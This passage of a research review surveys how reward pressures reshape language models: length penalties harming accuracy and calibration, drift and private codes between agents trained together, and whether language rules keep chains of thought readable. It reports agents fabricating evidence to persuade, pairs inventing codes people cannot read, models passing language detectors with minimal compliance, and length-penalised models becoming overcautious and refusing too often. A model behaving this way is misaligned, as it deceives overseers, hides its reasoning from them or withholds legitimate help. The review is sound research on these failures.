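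The comparison is a little unfair to the curve method. Its win rates are all within two points of 50%, and the researchers did not tune it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate when they trained with it. The projection also had an advantage on AlpacaEval because the researchers built it from long and short answers to the same prompt. In addition, Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. Still, the result shows that a correction can remove a bias from a whole collection of answers but leave or reverse it in the comparisons that determine the output.

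### A length penalty in a full training run

To see what a length correction does during training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. This has the form of a single-axis mitigation, with a fixed λ in place of an estimated weight. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for its group (here four answers to the same prompt). They trained with λ values of 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each.

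They then tested the models on new questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options. For TriviaQA, the model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, a method from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The table shows averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
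|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
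| Confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

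At λ = 8, the penalty shortened responses by about a sixth. MMLU accuracy held steady, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 56% to 41% while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also became less reliable for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The results at λ = 4 are in the same direction but too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

The λ = 0 runs separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Earlier research had found signs that reinforcement learning makes models more assertive, so comparing the penalised models only with the starting model could not have shown which of the two changed their confidence. The λ = 0 models went through the same training without the penalty, and their TriviaQA accuracy and confidence barely changed, which means the penalty caused the damage.

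### Relocated pressure or the cost of brevity?

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Alternatively, shorter answers may be worse because they leave out facts or reasoning. That would be a real drawback of the penalty, but it would not mean the pressure had moved.

Brevity alone is a poor explanation for the TriviaQA result, because a guess and a probability take only a few words at any value of λ, which leaves little detail to lose. However, the starting model may sometimes have used extra words to work towards its guess. The steady MMLU score suggests that the model could still recognise right answers but had become worse at producing its own.

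A length penalty could also plausibly make a model sound more confident, because it adds to an existing pressure to drop hedges. Other researchers have found that reward models give an identical answer a higher score when it states higher confidence, and Fein and colleagues showed that a hedge greatly reduces the score of a right answer. The hedge they used is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 the length penalty reduces the score by roughly another 0.7 points.

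Optimization could also shift to other features that the reward model favored. In an independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe, Skywork-Llama-8B rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

The sizes of the changes fit this account less well. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points. Only 4 of those points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from lower accuracy. Sounding surer does not by itself make a model less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show how one would lead to the other.

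Overcorrection could account for much of the lost accuracy. At λ = 8 the model's answers were 22 tokens shorter than before any training, so the penalty did far more than cancel the 12 tokens that training had added. The reward model itself already penalised wordy answers to maths problems, although it favoured longer answers on AlpacaEval. A penalty that large may have damaged the model's free-form answers in general, and the rise in confidence may have been a smaller side effect.

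Refusals are another possible explanation. In 2025, Miao and colleagues applied a similar length penalty to three other models and found that quality still declined late in training, and that the models became overcautious and refused too often. A refusal is short, and on TriviaQA it would count as a wrong answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely explanation, and the rise in stated confidence fits poorly with a more cautious model.

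There is good evidence that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy, at least for this one small model, reward model and dataset, but only suggestive evidence that some pressure moved to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly among the trained model's own responses. Repeating the λ = 8 runs after removing the uncertainty direction from the reward model could help separate the explanations. If accuracy still fell as far, the reward for sounding sure could not be the main cause.

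A length penalty might also push a model towards sycophancy, because telling people they were wrong seems to take more words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose author other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after accounting for differences between models and posts. When the researchers asked the same models for a bare verdict in a separate query, the verdicts were not reliably linked to the length of the full response.

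These are correlations in existing responses, and the training runs showed no clear increase in sycophancy. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. However, that test measures whether a model sticks to a fact under pressure, not whether it tells someone that they behaved badly.

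## If agents trained together must speak English, do their words keep their meaning?

In the length experiments, a reward model scored the text. When researchers train two agents to complete a task together by exchanging messages, the reward often depends only on how the task turns out. Requiring the messages to look like English is an obvious safeguard if people need to follow them. Researchers studied such requirements between 2017 and 2021, using models that are tiny by today's standards. They found that messages could look more like English while the words moved further from their English meanings. This finding is one origin of the wider worry about constraining form.

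### Why joint success pulls agents away from English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small language models to haggle over books, hats and balls. Both agents saw the same objects, but each had private values for them. They exchanged messages, then separately recorded what they had agreed. Each agent's reward was the value of the objects it got, or zero if the two records disagreed. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The models then wrote fluently but accepted bad offers, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which two models negotiated with each other about 4,000 times.

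When both models kept learning, their messages stopped being human language. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's talk about the project, shows one that begins "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating. This is language drift, in which a model's wording or word meanings move away from ordinary human use during training. The researchers limited it by freezing one of the two models and by following every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on the human conversations. The learning model then beat its frozen partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average. But against people it scored 4.3, slightly less than the 4.7 scored by the model trained only to imitate people, and fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal.

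*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) uses a minimal game to explain why meanings drift. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, which presses a button. The right button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. The reward depends on the shape and the button, not on the message, so the agents can play perfectly if both use the words as English speakers do or if both swap the meanings of "red" and "blue".

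Let $p$ be the probability that the instructor sends the command an English speaker would send, and $q$ the probability that the executor does what the command says. Training changes them at the rates

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each agent therefore adapts to how the other currently uses the words. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with swapped meanings whenever $p + q$ starts below 1. Suppose the executor follows English 60% of the time but the instructor only 30%. The pair succeeds 46% of the time at first and every time after training, because the instructor always writes "push blue" for a triangle and the executor always presses red in response. Both commands are correct English, so no test of their form would reveal the swap.

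### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure drift at every step. Agent A reads a French image caption and writes an English message. Agent B reads only the message and translates it into German. Both agents had already learned to translate by training on a collection of talks, so A's messages were at first real, if imperfect, English. The agents were then trained together on 30,000 images with captions in all three languages, but the researchers used the English captions only to check A's messages.

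Agent A's reward is the logarithm of the probability that agent B assigns to the correct German caption after reading agent A's message. Agent B learns to produce the correct German from whatever agent A sends. If agent A starts using a word in a new way, agent B can learn the new use, and neither loses any reward.

To keep the messages English, the researchers added a term for "Englishness":

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + w\,\log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message})$$

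Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that a separate language model, trained on ordinary English, assigns to the message, and $w$ sets how much this probability counts. The term is a surface constraint because the language model is given the message but not the French caption or the image, so a message can be likely English and still describe the wrong scene.

Some versions also had a grounding term, which rewarded messages that another model could match to the right image. This term does depend on meaning, since a fluent sentence about the wrong thing matches the image badly. In every version the researchers capped message length, because agent A otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

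The table gives BLEU scores, a standard measure of how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translation (higher is better). The ranges cover four language models trained on different text.

| Training | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only agent B learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no added term | 12.38 | 24.51 |
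| Both learn, grounding only | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, Englishness only | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both learn, Englishness and grounding | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Without an added term, the German improved by about 8 points but the English lost almost 15. The Englishness term prevented roughly 60% to 85% of that loss, depending on the language model. It also improved the German, so the agents did not need strange English to do the task well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added terms help by narrowing the possible messages to a more stable language.

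The term worked best when the language model was trained on image captions, probably because such a model favours the right kind of content as well as good grammar. A caption-trained language model without grounding (25.05) beat one trained on Wikipedia with grounding (23.65), so a well-chosen constraint on form can work better alone than a poorly matched one does with grounding.

### More like English, but further from the meaning

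Adding grounding to the same language model raised the English score by a further 1.1 to 2.0 points, a modest gain. Lee and colleagues also measured how probable the messages were as English. By that measure, messages trained with the Englishness term alone were slightly better than the grounded ones, so a developer who monitored only Englishness would have picked the system whose messages had drifted further from what the French captions meant.

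BLEU alone is weak evidence about meaning, because it also penalises harmless changes of wording. Counts of individual words are clearer evidence. Lee and colleagues checked, this time on the talks, how often agent A produced a word when the human translation contained it.

| Type of word | No added term | Englishness | Englishness and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Articles and similar words | 57% | 72% | 74% |
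| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The Englishness term restored many of the small grammatical words, but it barely changed the nouns and verbs, and the adjectives got worse. In one example, the French described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The message trained for Englishness alone was "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. It omitted the jacket's colour, which the grounded message kept. This version often added quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions. The extra reward for likely English had apparently encouraged padding of its own.

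The best-known example of changed meaning is a model that used "punk" for "child". Nothing in its training data linked the two words, but the model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contained "child". Agent B had learned the new meaning and correctly wrote "Kind", the German for child. This example comes from a single model, and Lee and colleagues saw such swaps mainly when there was no added term. They saw fewer with the Englishness term and none once they added grounding. The Englishness term therefore seems to have reduced word swaps as well as bad grammar, even though it cannot detect a swap directly, because a sentence like "A punk is sitting on a rock" is still reasonable English.

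Grounding without the Englishness term did not work well either, raising the English score only from 12.38 to 14.20. A jumble of words can match the right image without forming an easily readable sentence.

### True sentences with a private meaning

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tried a stricter constraint. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener must pick the right scene. The speaker draws 20 captions from a frozen image-captioning model and learns only which one to send, so training can't change how the captions are written.

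This constrains form, since every message comes from a model of ordinary captions. It also partly constrains meaning, because the frozen model describes the target scene. It doesn't stop the listener from adapting. The table compares the listener that trained alongside each speaker with people who received the same messages. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
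|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on success alone | 98% | 50% |
| Caption model, no further training | 77% | 78% |
| Caption model retrained for success, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Caption model retrained for success, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Chooses captions by a learned score | 92% | 81% |
| Chooses captions by predicting the listener's pick | 83% | 86% |

Retraining the caption model for success made it less useful to people, even with a KL penalty. Having the speaker choose among fixed captions helped people, especially when it explicitly estimated which scene a listener would pick. Even then, words could change meaning. A speaker that chose captions by a learned score sometimes said "tree" where it should have said "ground".

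Lazaridou and colleagues then gave the speaker only captions that people had written for the target scene, so every available message was fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, people picked the right scene 92% of the time and the trained listener did so 88% of the time. When training also adjusted both agents' image-processing networks, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

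In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the message had come to mean something more specific to the two agents, such as that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that the image was darker. They call this pragmatic drift, where the speaker relies on an interpretation that a human listener would not share. It is harder to detect than a false or ungrammatical sentence, because the sentence is both true and grammatical. The drift did little damage here, since people still did about as well with this speaker as with a simple rule that picked the most distinctive human caption (87%).

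### Limiting how partners adapt to each other

A private code needs a partner that learns it, so one remedy is to freeze the listener. This prevents the listener from adapting without restricting the speaker's wording. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) also trains only the speaker, partly for this reason. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the learning listener with a frozen one that had learned from human captions, people's success with the retrained caption model rose from 69% to 75%. Their success hardly changed with the speaker that predicted the listener's pick, and it fell slightly with another speaker. A speaker can also learn the quirks of a frozen listener. The speaker that chose captions by a learned score reached 93% success with its frozen listener but 86% with people.

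Freezing agent A in the translation game kept its English unchanged, but the German scored only 22.37, nearly 6 points below the best result with both agents learning.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both partners adapt for a while and then discard some of what they have learned. They copy a "student" that writes English to make a "teacher", which trains with the German agent for a limited time. The teacher then translates a batch of French captions, and the student learns to imitate those translations for a limited number of steps. After the German agent has adjusted to the student, the cycle repeats. The method draws on research into how human languages evolve. A learner that sees few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so the exceptions tend to disappear between generations.

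Seeded iterated learning works by restricting which new habits survive, without using images or a training term that rewards English-like messages. In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. With a cap on message length, the English score fell by 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. In a separate test, a model tried to find the right image from the message, and the results showed no loss of meaning.

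The messages still went wrong around rare words. A consistent swap, such as "punk" for "child", might in principle also survive, since a student could imitate it easily. The pressure also remained. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score began to drop sharply while the German score kept rising.

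Mixing human translations into the training, as Lewis and colleagues had done with conversations, works mainly by constraining form and meaning together, because the examples show how people use words. With enough weight on the human data, this method preserved the English slightly better than seeded iterated learning did, but its German score was up to 3.6 points lower. When Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and putting more weight on the human data only delayed this. The collapse began when the updates from the human data and from the task started pulling the model in opposite directions, although the researchers could not show that this caused it. Using the human data to train the teacher in seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse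 and gave the best English score of the methods they compared.

Jacob and colleagues instead gave one executor several instructors with different tasks. In their two-button game, a second instructor needs the opposite buttons, so for that instructor a triangle calls for blue. If the instructors start with the same habits, their initial effects on the executor cancel out, and the instructors adapt to how the executor uses the words. The researchers prove that, in this case, an executor that starts by following English more than half the time will never swap the meanings. The proof covers only this very simple game.

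They also tested the idea in a strategy game where an instructor commands an army through an executor. The meaning of the commands still drifted, even though the instructor could choose only from 500 that people had written. An executor trained with one instructor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordmen, which was an advantage because spearmen were slightly stronger. Its probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over the unit types, came to 2.98. For an executor that served three instructors, each in a version of the game with different unit strengths, the total was 1.98, about a third lower.

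This remedy stabilises meaning only indirectly, by limiting private agreements between two partners. The shared executor also won more often with an instructor that imitated people (60.7% to 48.4%). But its advantage was almost as large with the instructor it trained with (76.5% to 65.7%), so much of the difference may reflect better play in general.

### Self-play between larger language models

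Language can also drift in a single model's reasoning, as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports, but agents that talk to each other have extra ways to avoid a constraint. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates must work out which of the other players is the imposter, discussing their suspicions before they vote. When the KL penalty was too weak, the discussions turned into random tokens and the models stopped improving.

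When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes settled on saying nothing, another failure that had little to do with grammar. They sent blank lines and voted against whoever spoke, which was the imposter. This won nearly every game at first, though it would fail against an imposter who knew the trick. Sarkar and colleagues fixed it by freezing one crewmate, so that the group could not rely on everyone following a new convention. The trained crewmates then accused suspects and cited evidence in recognisable English. Their words kept their ordinary meaning, but the crewmates sometimes made up the evidence. The reward for a message depended on whether it moved the others towards the right suspect, so persuasive false evidence could be rewarded as much as a true report.

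*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both to write difficult requests and to answer them. The KL penalty discouraged meaningless requests, but in some experiments the exchange still degenerated. With one reward model, the model answered most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. Adding a score for the quality of the whole exchange, including whether the request was clear and whether the answer addressed it, allowed training to continue more or less indefinitely. Whether this score is needed seems to depend on the reward model. In the main test, which used a different reward model, the model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model when trained with the quality score and 40.1% when trained without it.

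Current models can stop writing in English without further training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) paired agents running on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a fictional medical emergency. One agent could see an alien patient's symptoms, and the other had the treatment instructions. With a limit of 2,000 characters per round, the agents wrote in English, though nobody required it, and succeeded in 92% of rounds.

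The researchers then cut the limit to 150 characters and let the agents discuss their methods between rounds. The shorter limit created pressure to abandon English, and many pairs invented codes. In one, "@L12gA" meant that the other agent should sound a gentle tone near all six of the patient's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most attempts under the tight limit still failed, and the pairs that kept to abbreviated English did especially badly.

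Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions about the code. The more rounds the newcomer had seen, the better the pair did, although results varied widely. Llama-3.3-70B, an older and weaker model, never invented a code but could partly learn one that Sonnet agents had created. Freezing a partner's weights stopped the small models of 2017 to 2020 from learning a private language, but a current model can pick one up from the conversation, which weakens the case for freezing.

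## What does a language requirement on a model's reasoning change?

A reasoning model can develop a private code without a partner, because its chain of thought only has to be useful to the model itself. Developers often want people to be able to read the reasoning too, so some reward or instruct a model to reason in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning written in the required language may still not explain how the model reached its answer.

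### Why RLVR leaves the wording free

Under RLVR, which scores only the final answer, a model's expected reward is its chance of reaching the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$, added up over every piece of reasoning $z$ it might write:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is how often the model writes $z$, and the second is how often $z$ leads to the right answer. Nothing else about $z$ affects the reward, so a mix of English and Chinese gets as much reward as clear English if it leads to the right answer equally often.

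The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero almost exactly this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward covered correct answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A KL penalty can keep a model's wording close to that of a reference model, but DeepSeek used a weak penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its original wording.

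By the formula for the trained model, two pieces of reasoning that lead to the right answer equally often keep their original relative odds. So even when a model is free to mix languages, mixing should spread, apart from chance, only if it brings more correct answers or tends to accompany something that does. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a small model examined at several points in its training. Mixing increased as training went on. Within the groups of responses that the algorithm compared, mixed responses also did better than single-language ones, so training reinforced them.

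They then compared published models on a Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not gone through RLVR, switched languages in 9% of its solutions, compared with 77% for QwQ-32B-Preview, which had. Many of the switches look practical. For instance, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. The models also differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison alone can't show that RLVR caused the difference.

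Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate reasoning written in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. On MMATH, a hard maths test, it then wrote an average of 83% of its reasoning steps in the language of the question. Next they trained it using RLVR, with a reward for correct answers and none for language. Accuracy rose from 21% to 33%, but RLVR also moved the model back to reasoning in English, and the share of steps in the question's language fell to 1%.

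### What it costs to keep to one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

Training adds this fraction to the rest of the reward. A chain of thought with 10% of its words in Chinese therefore loses 0.1 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, that much mixing still increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward made the reasoning more readable and slightly reduced performance. In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

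The reward counts words rather than switches between languages. On the Chinese problems that Li, Xin and colleagues used, R1 wrote 0.4% of its text in another language, compared with 0.8% for its predecessor, R1-Zero. But R1 switched languages at least once in 27% of problems, and R1-Zero did so in only 11%. R1 also had extra training besides the language reward, and the researchers suspect that their way of generating text, which always picks the most probable token, may have affected the result.

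To measure what language mixing contributes, the researchers prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). However, as they acknowledge, blocking words mid-sentence may itself lower accuracy, so the loss of a useful second language may not explain the whole drop.

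The same restriction helped on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The researchers think the model was trained on such questions mostly in Chinese and lost accuracy by habitually switching to English. They also trained a small network to predict whether each switch would help, then used it to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao questions. The model's own language switching therefore seems useful but sometimes poorly timed.

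The effect of a language rule on accuracy depends heavily on which language it requires. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave three models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted the script in which they could reason. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in the native script gave the lowest accuracy. Forcing the models to use Latin script for the Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115%. A rule can therefore improve performance if it moves a model towards a language it handles well. When *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) added a language-consistency reward, accuracy fell most in languages with little training text.

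A language requirement disadvantages some users more than others. Most of these models reason best in English, which suits an English-speaking overseer, but a student who needs an explanation in Thai or Swahili is asking for something harder.

The method of enforcing the rule also matters. Prompting the model to use a language is easy but can lower accuracy. In *LANG* (2026), a prompt raised one small model's language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1%, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of training. One rewarded only correct answers, and another added a bonus of 0.1 when the response as a whole was in the question's language.

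Their own method introduces the requirement gradually. At first, a correct response earns the bonus if at least 10% of its steps are in the right language. Each time 90% of correct responses meet the threshold, it rises by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five languages, with the share of steps in the question's language in brackets.

| Model size and maths test | No language reward | Language reward | Gradual language reward |
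|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, MMATH | 32.9% (1%) | 26.8% (93%) | 33.0% (98%) |
| 4 billion, MMLU-ProX | 75.8% (2%) | 69.0% (92%) | 73.9% (97%) |
| 8 billion, MMATH | 40.0% (7%) | 31.8% (98%) | 38.3% (98%) |
| 8 billion, MMLU-ProX | 81.2% (21%) | 77.2% (98%) | 79.0% (99%) |

The ordinary language reward lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The gradual version recovered all of that loss in one case, about three quarters in two, and a little under half in the last. It also started from a different model, one trained on English reasoning with 30% of the steps translated, so the gradual schedule may not explain the whole gain. Still, a good part of the loss seems to come from how abruptly developers impose the requirement.

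Rewarding the language of a response as a whole also lets a model earn the reward while writing some of its steps in another language. Wang, Liu and colleagues show a response to a Thai question in which many lines begin with a little Thai and continue in formulas and bits of English. The response contained enough Thai to pass the language detector. They also tested M-Thinker, an earlier training method that checks the language of the whole response. On MMATH, about a third of the smaller model's correct answers after M-Thinker training had more than a tenth of their steps in another language. This is relocation on a small scale, and checking each step separately removes much of it.

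### Does a free choice of reasoning language protect the answer?

If users only need to read the answer, a developer could constrain only the answer's language and let the model reason in whatever language works best. Shafique and Marchisio tried this in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (August 2026). They told two small reasoning models to answer maths problems in the language of the question, but did not specify a reasoning language. The problems covered eight languages and four levels of difficulty.

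With no rule on the language of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave fewer than 90% of its answers to the hardest problems in the requested language for six of the eight languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning did so for seven. When both models also had to reason in the question's language, the count was six for each. Lifting the rule on reasoning therefore made little difference, and it did not ensure that the models answered in the requested language.

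A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, did better. It never reasoned in Arabic when instructed to, yet in each of the eight languages at least 90% of its answers to the hardest problems were in the requested language. Wang, Lange and colleagues had likewise found that models mix languages mostly in their reasoning and tend to answer in the user's language. Reasoning in a requested language and answering in it seem to be separate skills. In *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason in a specified language reasoned in Swahili on 99.6% of Swahili questions but answered only 24% of them in Swahili.

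Instructions to reason in a given language can also fail as problems get harder. When Shafique and Marchisio told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to reason in Swahili, it did so on 90% of the easiest problems but only 2% of those at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 4.5% on the easiest problems to 35.7% on the harder ones, probably because it had switched to a language in which it could do the maths. A developer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model reasoned well in Swahili on the harder problems.

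### Must a limit on drift also limit reward?

A language rule can keep the reasoning in English, but the English can itself drift, as it did between agents trained together. Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller give a formal account of this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, from October 2026. They measure drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

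Here $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for the question $x$. Nobody can calculate it, but the proofs assume only that it exists. The measure applies to the reasoning and the answer together.

The usual KL penalty increases when a model writes things that the reference model would rarely write. Sullivan and Koller's measure works in the opposite direction and increases when a model fails to write things that people would. If a model gives zero probability to anything a person might write, its measured drift is infinite.

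They prove three theorems, the first of which shows that the reward in RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. The proof imagines a model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Blending more of this model into the starting model never lowers the expected reward, and the drift grows without bound. Real training need not follow this path.

The second theorem is about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example solutions. SFT scores the reasoning as well as the answer, so as long as the model doesn't get worse at predicting the examples, it has to keep giving reasonable probability to similar text. This puts a finite limit on how far the model can drift. The limit could be high, because the theorem only proves that one exists.

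The third theorem is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to keep reasoning readable. It states that for any limit on language drift, there is a looser limit under which the model can earn more reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't limit drift without also limiting performance.

But the proof depends on the model becoming certain of its answers. The model with the highest expected reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so the best model has infinite drift by this measure, regardless of how it writes.

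Suppose people solve an easy sum with sound reasoning but miscopy the final answer 10% of the time. A model writes exactly the same reasoning, with the words meaning the same things, but miscopies the answer less often.

| Model's chance of a slip | Drift by Sullivan and Koller's measure | KL divergence in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
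| 0.0001% | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.11 |

Each tenfold cut in slips adds about 0.23 to the drift, although a reader of the reasoning would notice no change. The divergence in the other direction, which the KL penalty uses, levels off at about 0.11.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in their theorem can occur entirely in the answers, but they argue that the meaning of the reasoning must then have changed. Their example is a task so hard that people usually reason their way to a wrong answer. If a model keeps writing the same kind of wrong reasoning but gives right answers, the text no longer means what it used to.

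The reply is good for that case, because a monitor who read the text would learn little about where the answer came from. But it doesn't cover the example of the slips, where the reasoning was already right and the model only reports its result more reliably.

The reply also doesn't cover a model that improves its reasoning in plain language. Suppose one person in a hundred solves a problem correctly, and a model learns to write that person's solution every time. The model has drifted far, because it no longer writes the mistakes of the other 99, yet every sentence is ordinary English and supports the answer. A correct new proof in clear prose would count as drift for the same reason.

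So the theorem shows that a model can't both match the way people write, mistakes included, and earn the highest possible reward. It doesn't establish whether a model can earn that reward while writing legible English, or how much reward it would lose under a given limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the loss may be very small for some tasks. They report no experiment on this theorem, but they cite the small performance loss from DeepSeek's language-consistency reward as consistent with it. That loss came from one method of enforcement, so it doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable.

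### Can other models follow the reasoning?

The experiment that Sullivan and Koller do report compares RLVR with SFT. They used each method to train three small models that had only learned to predict text (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

They couldn't measure drift directly, so they used legibility as a stand-in. They cut off each piece of reasoning at 10% of its length, then at 20%, and so on up to 90%. Three other small models then predicted the original model's answer, whether or not it was correct, from the truncated reasoning alone, without the question.

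The table shows the area between the RLVR and SFT legibility curves. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The researchers repeated the test with model versions that had similar accuracy, because weaker models might reason less clearly. In the last column, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, SFT | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy | Difference with sibling readers |
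|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

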